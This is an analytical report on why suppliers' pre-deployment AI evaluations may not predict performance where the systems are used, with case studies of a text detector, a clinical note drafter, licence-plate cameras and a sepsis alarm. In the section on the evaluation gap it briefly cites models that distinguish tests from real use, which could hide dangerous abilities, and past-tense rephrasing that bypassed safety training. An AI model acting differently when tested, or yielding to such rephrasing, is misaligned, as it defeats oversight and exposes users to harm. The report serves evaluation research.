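# Whether a supplier's pre-deployment evaluation of an AI model can stand in for evidence from the setting where it is used

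## What a supplier's evaluation says and what a user needs to know

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before it goes on sale or into service. Large developers usually publish their results at release in a model card or system card. This document lists scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and the outcome of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The supplier is the organisation that develops or sells the model, or a product containing it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, police force, employer or bank. There is often a downstream developer between them, which builds its own product on another firm's model.

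When a supplier says it has evaluated a model, the deployer buying it has to decide what that implies for its own patients, suspects or job applicants. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, report that buyers commonly accept the published results as they stand, partly because reading a score requires no computing. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for their own organizations without clear evidence of where the value or the risk will fall.

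### Statement, result, method and evidence of use

A supplier may declare only that a test took place. It may add the result, such as a score of 92%, and may also describe the method: which questions it used, how many, who marked the answers and by what standard. Evidence of use is data on how the model performs in the deployer's own setting, with its people, tasks, records, software, working habits and supervision. The supplier's declaration provides none of this evidence, which comes from a local test, a trial or monitoring once the model is in use.

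Reuel and colleagues scored how much reports disclose about their evaluations on a scale from 0 to 3. A report scores 0 if it does not mention a subject, 1 for a vague mention ("We check for X"), 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. They applied the scale to 186 reports that developers issued at release and to 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven subjects including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, below the score for a vague mention, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies nearly always had something to report on it, while a developer's report scored 0 whenever it left the subject out. The sampling of outside studies does not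 affect the low developer average. The scale measures only disclosure, so a bad test can still score 3 if it is fully described.

Users need to know how an evaluation was done even when its result looks complete. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early model from the developer Anthropic. Four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the 1.2% is a share of prompts, not responses. Users receive single responses, and nobody outside the company can work out from the card how often a single response is harmful.

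Schwartz and Waters likewise complain that people who cite an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of answers in which a model makes things up) seldom say 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions.

### What independence adds

A buyer who distrusts the supplier's figures may look for someone else's. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluators, who work in-house; second-party evaluators, who work under contract; and third-party evaluators, who are independent. Third-party evaluators have no conflict of interest, are much more numerous, and bring expertise that the supplier's staff may lack.

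NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. An evaluator can check whether the system performs as the supplier claims, within the stated limits, or test it against criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims has the practical advantage of yielding yes-or-no findings, and consumer protection law already punishes false claims. The accounting firm PwC proposed to NTIA a scheme modeled on financial audits, in which management asserts that it meets a standard and an outside firm vouches for the assertion.

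All this makes a result more credible, but it doesn't make the result fit the buyer's setting. Suppose a supplier reports 92% on a set of medical exam questions, and a university repeats the test and also gets 92%. A clinic now has better reason to believe the figure for exam questions, but it has learned nothing new about how the model would perform with its own patients.

External validation and local validation are defined by where the data come from, regardless of who runs the test. External validation tests a model on data from a site not used in building the model, while local validation tests it on the deployer's own data. A supplier can therefore carry out a local validation on a customer's premises, and even extensive tests by an independent laboratory may not resemble any customer's work.

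Independent evidence can also fit the setting of use less well, because the company selling a system often has the fullest data on its use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of Waymo, the driverless-car company. A study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with riders and no human driver could compare crashes per mile with human benchmarks. Public crash databases do not allow this comparison because they lack the mileage, so the study needed records from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication of such work, rather than concluding that it is invalid.

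### The model, its configuration and its context

Most published tests have the model as their object, while the buyer will live with something larger. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the relation as

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system. M is the model itself, the numerical weights fixed by training. S is what they call scaffolding and this report calls the configuration. It is everything that the supplier, a downstream developer or the deployer places around the model, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents, tools, memory, filters and hosting. C is the context, meaning the users, tasks and oversight.

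They compare two imaginary products for doctors, both built on the same model. Product A passes each question straight to the model and shows the first reply. Product B has the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction, A answers without asking about the patient, while B points out what information is missing and waits for it. Both products use the same weights, so every test of the weights gives the same result for both, even though the products behave differently in a way that matters to the patient.

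In statistics, a quantity is identifiable from some kind of evidence if different values of the quantity would produce different evidence. Here, two values of B are consistent with the same evidence about M, so no further testing of M, however careful, can distinguish them. Inferring B from M requires holding S and C fixed or assuming that they make no difference.

The logic is hard to fault, but it shows only that S and C could change behaviour, not by how much. If B hardly varied across configurations, a model-level score would be good enough for most buyers. An experiment by the same researchers suggests that the amount of variation differs from model to model. The argument is also weaker when a supplier sells a finished product and tests it whole, because the supplier has then fixed S, at least until the customer changes a setting, and only the context remains unknown.

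Context includes what people do with the output. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, note that a model's answer may be one piece of evidence among many, or a draft decision that a person confirms or revises. An error of the same size does different damage in each case, so they want evaluators to compare the decisions the whole process reaches with and without the model.

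Adding a study of the human part to a study of the model may not close the gap, even when both studies are sound. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the questioner supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who review a research tool's drafts catch 99% of its fabricated citations. But suppose that on one request in five the tool fails to find a controlling precedent and cites only real cases. A fifth of the finished memos are then defective even though both percentages are correct, because the benchmark never tested searching and the reviewers were looking for fabrications.

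Reynolds requires two results to match in five respects before they can be joined: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. A buyer can check any supplier's figure in the same way, by asking whether the

 supplier tested this product or only the model inside it, whether the cases were like the buyer's own, whether the test used the buyer's documents and settings, whether the testers counted the error that would hurt the buyer, and whether they tested the current version. Any mismatch calls for further evidence, or at least an argument that the difference is harmless.

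Even when the five match, the inference can fail. Reynolds supposes that reviewers catch 90% of faulty drafts on average across several systems. The systems with the best benchmark scores might mostly fail by leaving things out, while the weaker ones invent citations that any reviewer would spot. The 90% would then overstate the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch from the systems a buyer would choose.

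### Three conditions for inferring use from a test

According to Kaur, a test result supports a conclusion about behaviour in use only if the test has enough cases to tell a real difference from chance, those cases represent the ones the model will be given in use, and success on them carries over to cases that were not in the test.

A tester can calculate how many cases are enough to detect a given failure rate. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, one can be 95% confident that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is good evidence against common failures, because a model that failed once in a hundred would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. But a model that failed once in a thousand would pass them all 59% of the time, and the tester would need almost 3,000 prompts to bring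 that figure under 5%.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often write families of prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. If each family has 25 prompts, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample size from 520 prompts to about 150.

Rare failures matter because deployers use models many times. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of incidents in 100,000 queries is 100. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that gives each model the same 90 prompts repeatedly, for 9,000 responses in all. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by roughly a factor of ten in the number of incidents this method predicts.

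Making a test larger does not make its cases more representative. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, using two standard measures of textual similarity. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is limited evidence about attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users. A set of harmful prompts ought to look unlike ordinary use, and it might still closely resemble a real attacker's prompts. Even without this comparison, a clean result on one mix of cases puts no upper limit on failures in another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. The failures could all lie in cases that were almost absent from the test but make up most of the user's work.

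A model also has to succeed when the wording changes, since it may have learned to refuse only a particular phrasing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used another model to rewrite harmful queries 25 times each, and found that a rewrite with the same meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So results from a single prompt, even one tested thousands of times, are a poor guide to how the model will respond to similar prompts.

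### The same model on a different mix of cases

Suppose a model does two types of task. It fails on 1% of type A and 11% of type B. The supplier tests it on a mix of 90% A and 10% B, and reports the overall failure rate:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 11% = 2%

A deployer whose work is 30% A and 70% B will see

0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 11% = 8%

The supplier's figure was correct, and the deployer gets four times the failures from an unchanged model. In general the overall rate is the sum, over all types of case, of each type's share multiplied by its failure rate:

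R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where the shares w add up to 1. The calculation rests on one assumption, that the failure rate within each type is the same in both places. If the deployer's type B cases are harder than the supplier's, or its staff word them differently, then the 11% is wrong as well and no reweighting will rescue it.

Where the assumption is reasonable, a buyer that knows its own mix can use the formula to work out its own failure rate from the supplier's test, without running a new one. But it needs the rate for each type. A model that fails on 2% of A and 2% of B would also have a headline rate of 2%, and it would fail on 2% of every buyer's work, whatever the mix. The buyer cannot tell from the headline rate alone which of these models it has. Reynolds says suppliers have a duty to keep and share results in enough detail for later users to check the claim they need to make,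 through controlled access if the data are sensitive.

The mix can also reverse a choice between products. A rival that fails on 3% of both types has a higher failure rate than the first model on the supplier's mix (3% against 2%) but a lower one on the deployer's (3% against 8%). *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a real example. It combines scores on four benchmarks, with mathematics at 70% of the total, and finds that the preferred combination of model and prompting strategy depends on the weights.

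Reweighting does not always make much difference. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) studied systems in which one language model revises another's answers. Grouping the questions by length and changing the mix moved the predicted result by only about half a percentage point. The paper warns that this does not make the pooled rate a fixed property of the model, because grouping the cases another way might matter a great deal.

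### The same alarm at a different base rate

Many systems in hospitals and police forces sort cases in two: sepsis or no sepsis, match or no match. Such a system gives each case a score and raises an alert above a chosen threshold. Suppliers often report its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The people who answer the alerts need to know something else, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. That depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the cases examined:

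PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Take an alarm with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, and 1,000 patients.

| Base rate | True cases | True cases flagged | False alerts | All alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 116 | 16% |

At the higher base rate, about two in three alerts are for a sick patient. At the lower one, fewer than one in six are. The alarm is equally good at telling sick patients from well ones in both places, but where the base rate is lower, more well patients can set it off.

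A supplier that tests on a specialist ward and sells to a general hospital can therefore publish accurate figures and still deliver an alarm that staff learn to ignore. With a higher threshold, the model would give fewer false alerts but miss more true cases. Another common figure, the AUROC, does not reveal the problem because it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It is the probability that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random other case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection.

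As with the mix of tasks, the calculation depends on an assumption, here that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting. If they change, the buyer faces two errors and can predict only the base-rate error from the supplier's figures.

### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, and can do it again, has shown that the model can produce the explanation. If the tester tries and gets nothing, the model may still be able to produce it, because a model that does so only on rare occasions would probably have yielded nothing too. Kaur shows that more passes do very little to rule out a failure that is rare enough.

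Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure when the question is how often a model fails. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, and has the results of a 520-prompt test. No harmful answers would multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. A single harmful answer would also favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. If the rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result would favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and a single failure would favour the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. For a test of this size, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that. A clean result is thus strong evidence about common failures but close to worthless about very rare ones, which are often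 the catastrophic ones.

A failure that the supplier found in the bare model can also occur in any product built on it, unless something in the product's configuration blocks it, which the deployer can check. Before relying on a passing result in a new setting, the deployer needs a reason to believe that its own cases are like the tested ones.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not "reliably predict" how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. The report covers general-purpose AI and evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, provided guidance.

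Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three weaknesses in testing. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after. A multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, and some models have seen the questions in training. Second, benchmark scores do not capture some problems that appear in use. When researchers in one study adjusted language models to sound warmer, the models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores stayed much the same. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model will fail. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense bypassed some models' safety training.

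Pre-deployment tests tend to overstate how useful a model is and may understate how dangerous it is. One coding agent wrote working code, but people still had to spend considerable effort documenting and tidying it before a real project could use it. The report notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

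The report finds that tests do not *reliably* predict how a model will perform in use, which is a weaker claim than saying they never do. It gives no general figure for the gap between test results and performance in use, so a buyer of one product for one task cannot use it to estimate how wrong the supplier's number is likely to be.

### How far to rely on the supplier

Some people argue that the supplier's evidence is enough, for reasons beyond convenience. Laboratory tests are reproducible and let buyers compare products on equal terms, which would be impossible if every deployment were treated as a separate case. Suppliers also have specialists and can test at scale. A clinic that tries a model on 50 of its own cases and sees no failures can claim only that the failure rate is below about 6%; the same arithmetic gives a limit of 0.57% for AdvBench. A small local test is therefore much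 weaker evidence about rare harms. Modern economies also depend on firms accepting assurance from one another. NTIA points to finance, where firms rely on audited reports from their payroll processors instead of rechecking the payroll themselves. But each firm in that arrangement vouches for its own part, and the audit reports state explicitly that the service firm's controls depend on the customer's, so the customer still has work to do.

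The more common view among researchers is that supplier evidence is useful but incomplete. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep model-level tests but stop people drawing conclusions about deployment from them alone. Reuel and colleagues observe that testing a finished system requires knowledge of its context that the developer of the underlying model often lacks. Reynolds gives the most detailed account of what a deployer would do instead. He imagines an Ontario law firm with an AI research assistant built on a high-scoring model. The firm tries it on 200 past requests of each of two kinds, has lawyers review every draft, and will tolerate serious defects in up to 3% of finished memos. After review, one of the 200 memos on the enforceability of termination clauses has a serious defect, so the firm can be confident that the rate for such memos is under its limit. Of the 200 memos on periods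 of reasonable notice, 18 have serious defects, so the tool fails for that kind of request. The firm could not have predicted this difference from the model's benchmark score, which was the same for both. In Reynolds's term, the local evidence has *replaced* the supplier's score for this decision, without confirming or refuting it.

Data from real use are not automatically better evidence, however. Lin and colleagues show this with the reports California has required from companies testing self-driving cars, which count how often the automated system disengaged. People have used these counts to rank the companies, even though a disengagement is not the same as danger, the companies chose different roads and conditions, and some testing was left out of the reports. Crash counts without mileage are similarly misleading, because a firm with more cars on the road will have more crashes. A hospital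 makes the same mistake if it counts complaints about its chatbot but not conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that routine business figures, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, show whether a system serves the deployer's aims but not whether users can check what it tells them.

Some researchers also think that pre-deployment tests can be made predictive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that uses a small test to forecast whether a failure will occur somewhere in a much larger number of queries. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which is the representativeness condition. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to meet that condition by building the test from a sample of real traffic. This is promising for a developer's traffic as a whole, but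 it leaves a difficulty for a single deployer. The developer's traffic combines many settings, and the reweighting formula implies that a forecast can be right for the combined traffic but wrong for each setting.

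## Advertised accuracy figures that did not describe the product in use

Buyers often see a supplier's evaluation as a single percentage in an advertisement. Three disputes over such percentages involve a detector of AI-written text, a program that drafts hospital notes and a network of licence-plate cameras. A US regulator said the detector's figure was false for the kind of text customers gave it. The figure for the hospital notes had no stated unit, so readers could not tell what was being counted. The camera figure may well be true, but it measures how well the cameras read plates, whereas the police who complained were counting wrong alerts.

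### Workado's detector of AI-written text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sells a tool that judges whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. It advertised the tool as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, challenged the claim in April 2025. In a notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado had no competent and reliable evidence for the 98% figure, and that in testing the tool correctly classified only around 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

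The FTC traced the problem to the model's training data. Workado told customers that this data was wide-ranging and included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the complaint alleged that the company had trained the model only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. Its users were submitting marketing copy. Even if the detector did reach 98% accuracy on academic writing, a customer checking only marketing copy would have got accuracy close to the lower figure.

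In the notice, the 53% is a result for AI-generated text alone, which would make it the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. The FTC's announcement of the case describes it more loosely, as the accuracy on "general-purpose content". If the testers used only AI-generated text, they did not measure how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing, which is what a freelance writer under suspicion would most want to know. The detector would be no better than a coin toss only if it also flagged about half of all human writing. On either reading, the 53% contradicts the advertisement, because Workado had claimed 98% for every type of AI-generated text.

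Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI-content detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC. None of the proposed order's nine provisions imposed a fine. One required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim.

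The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made it, so the case did not depend entirely on the 53% figure. A claim can be unsubstantiated when it is made even if a later test confirms the number. An American buyer can therefore reasonably ask to see the evidence behind an advertised figure, since the supplier is supposed to have it already.

### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

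Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care inside the electronic health record. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the company's dispute with the Texas attorney general, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and fewer than one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, according to Healthcare Dive.

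The two rates are the same, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. It is unclear from the advertised wording whether "critical" and "severe" are two grades of error or two names for one, and whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per some other unit. If it is per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it is per sentence, and each summary has 20 sentences, the limit rises to 1,080. A hospital would also need to know who decided that an error was severe, and whether leaving out a patient's allergy counts as a hallucination.

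A rate this low is hard to establish under any definition. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 independent cases and find no severe errors. This follows from the same calculation that gave a limit of 0.57% for a clean run of 520 prompts. Pieces had produced more than enough summaries for such a test, but somebody would have had to compare each summary in the test with the patient's record.

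In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces over the hallucination rate it advertised. His office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have broken the state's deceptive trade practices law. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated the rate accurately. It also objected that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. "Likely inaccurate" is a weaker charge than the FTC's against Workado, which came with a competing measurement. The rate has no public definition, so an outsider cannot tell whether the state or the company is right.

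The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to behave in a certain way without admitting fault. Pieces paid no money. The agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. The law firm Manatt, in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, reports that Pieces must now clearly disclose the definition of any metric it uses in advertising. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, reports in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that Pieces can instead have a third-party auditor substantiate its claims. A definition lets a hospital work out whether the advertised rate covers the errors it fears. An auditor's approval makes the rate more credible, but the hospital still can't tell which errors it covers unless the auditor also publishes the definition.

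### Flock's plate readers in Roseville

Flock Safety leases roadside cameras to about 7,000 American police agencies. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software checks each plate against a "hotlist" of plates linked to stolen cars, felony warrants and other serious crimes. In 2026 Business Insider obtained records from the police in Roseville, California, showing that 71% of a set of Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 came from misread plates. In one case, according to Carscoops' *This California City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026), the software repeatedly misread a 9 as an 8 and so kept reporting an innocent driver's car as stolen. Some commentators compare the 71% with the 96% accuracy that Flock advertises. *Rules Of The Road*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, treats the difference between the two figures as the gap between controlled testing and real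 use.

The Roseville Police Department reports on its website that, of 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches. The positive predictive value was therefore 29%. The 71% is a share of alerts, so it excludes the many plates that the cameras read without setting off an alert.

The two percentages can both be true because very few passing cars are wanted. Suppose a million vehicles pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the software reads 96% of plates correctly. It will recognise 96 of the wanted cars, but it will also misread about 40,000 other plates. Nearly all of these misreadings trigger no alert, because the wrong number isn't on the hotlist. But if six in every thousand match a listed plate, they produce 240 false alerts. The police then receive 336 alerts, of which 71% are wrong. The numbers of wanted cars and chance matches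 are invented, but the example shows that most alerts can be false even when the software misreads few plates.

A count of alerts can't show whether the cameras in Roseville read 96% of plates correctly. To find out, someone would have to compare a random sample of readings with the photographs. Flock gives the 96% figure for optimal conditions, and the company says that Roseville's installation was unusual, with older hardware and rear-facing cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than it recommends. If so, the figure didn't describe Roseville's cameras, and their accuracy was probably lower.

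It is also unclear whether the 96% is a share of plates or of individual characters. Forrester takes it as a share of plates. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a public relations firm's analysis that makes a similar base-rate argument, takes it as a share of characters. If it is a share of characters, and errors in different characters are independent, only about 75% of seven-character plates would be read entirely correctly (0.96⁷). Fewer than one in a thousand of the misreadings would then have to match the hotlist for 71% of alerts to be wrong. Flock has separately claimed that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. Red Banyan notes that Flock has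 published no method that would reconcile the two figures.

Flock also makes a claim about the accuracy of its alerts. *Clocking Flock*, an August 2026 report in the trade magazine Security Management, quotes the company's website as saying that only nine of every million vehicle alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate. The magazine could not verify this. Roseville found 1,011 misreads in 1,427 alerts, and at Flock's rate it would take about 112 million alerts to produce that many. The most likely explanation is that Flock's figure counts only the errors that customers report. Such a count can be accurate and still miss nearly all the errors if busy dispatchers dismiss bad alerts without reporting them. Of all Flock's published figures, this one seems closest to what a police chief would want to know, but it may be the least informative.

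Roseville has kept the cameras, which it says have helped to solve serious crimes, and is working with Flock to improve them. None of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Before anyone stops a car, the department requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the hotlist entry and an officer to check the physical plate by eye. Other forces have been less careful, and the Institute for Justice has found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police stopped or jailed innocent people after a plate-reader error. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

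The institute attributes only about a third of these cases to the machines, so perfect reading would not have prevented them all. In Los Angeles, an inspector general's audit found that 161 of 498 hotlist alerts were false even though the cameras had read the plates correctly. Red Banyan explains that the police databases still listed recovered cars as stolen. A supplier's test of its reading software would not include this error, and the police, not the supplier, have to correct it.

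Flock concedes much of this in its own advice to buyers. *A Chief’s Guide to Evaluating License Plate Readers* (2026) warns that every vendor will claim strong accuracy and that "plate accuracy alone does not solve cases". Another guide, *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions*, recommends a focused trial by day and night, in different weather and at different vehicle speeds, which is local validation. Flock has been less welcoming to outside testers. IPVM, a firm that tests security equipment, says Flock would not respond when it asked about a collaborative test, and Red Banyan reports IPVM's complaint that Flock blocked it from buying the cameras at full price.

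### How checkable supplier declarations are

A buyer could have caught Workado's error by trying the detector on its own material. Thirty AI-written marketing texts would have been enough because the gap was so wide. A detector that is 98% accurate should miss about one of them, while one that is 53% accurate should miss about 14. A buyer could not have checked Pieces' rate this way until the company said what it had counted. If Flock's 96% is correct, repeating the test would only confirm it, so a police force has to ask for a different number, the share of alerts that are right.

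In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed that companies selling AI services publish a supplier's declaration of conformity, a standard document that buyers could check. Manufacturers in other industries already used these declarations to describe how they had tested a product. IBM's version, called a FactSheet, was to cover a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins, and suppliers would complete it voluntarily. IBM built FactSheets into its own software for managing AI models, but they did not become a common standard. Most developers adopted the model card, which researchers at Google proposed at about the same time. Some laws now require such documentation, but much of what suppliers publish is still voluntary, and they choose how much detail to give.

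Advertised accuracy figures usually come with too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. The EvalEval project collects published scores for thousands of models from many organisations and records what each source disclosed about its method. Its Evaluation Cards show that only about 3% of the scores come with complete documentation of the test set-up. A score misses this standard if a single required detail is absent, so some of the other 97% are partly documented, and they aren't necessarily wrong. But a buyer who gets a different result from one of these tests often can't tell whether the model is worse than advertised or the set-up was different.

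The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes a minimum for evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's industry department. They should state

- what the evaluation is for and which contexts of use it applies to;
- what they measured and how;
- which model or system they tested, with its version and settings;
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty;
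- any conflict of interest.

The first question would have been difficult for Workado because the honest answer was "academic writing". Answering the second would have shown what Pieces meant by "severe" and whether Flock was counting plates or characters. To illustrate uncertainty, the institute uses a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

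The institute also wants evaluators to withhold some information. If they publish a whole test set, developers may train later models on it, and details of successful attacks would help attackers. The institute suggests giving fuller information to trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, and to the developers themselves. A hospital or a police force buying a product is in neither group, so it would normally get only the public version. For anything more, it would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or run its own trial.

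## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Enough hospitals have run their own trials of one sepsis alarm to show how well its supplier's figures predict its performance there. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the alarm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, as part of its software in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, the software alerts staff.

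### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health care organisations that Epic did not name. Epic's documentation reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had played no part in building it. Across 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At Michigan's threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed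 the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before turning on the alarm. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a company representative says the threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* reports that Epic's own results showed a positive predictive value of 16% with a low threshold and 50% with a high one. Epic is right that a higher threshold would have spared Michigan many false alerts, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that the lower one missed, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

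The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, and the two sides also disagreed about how much this mattered. Epic told TechTarget that its model would probably have identified these patients, "who otherwise might have been missed". The Michigan researchers noted that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to answer about 38 alerts to find each one. That could be worthwhile if checking a patient takes two minutes, but may not be if it takes an hour or if staff stop answering alerts.

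### Why Epic and Michigan got different results

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits differ between hospitals and between departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies.

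Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." A later study by Cull and colleagues supports him. It tested version 1 at another hospital, using a definition based on diagnosis codes, and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital could therefore have confirmed Epic's figure by using Epic's definition and still learned little about whether the alarm would help its doctors treat patients sooner.

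Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. It calculated the results for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan three times, each time discarding more of the late scores.

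| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of them before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When scores produced after such an order were excluded, the model did no better than guessing.

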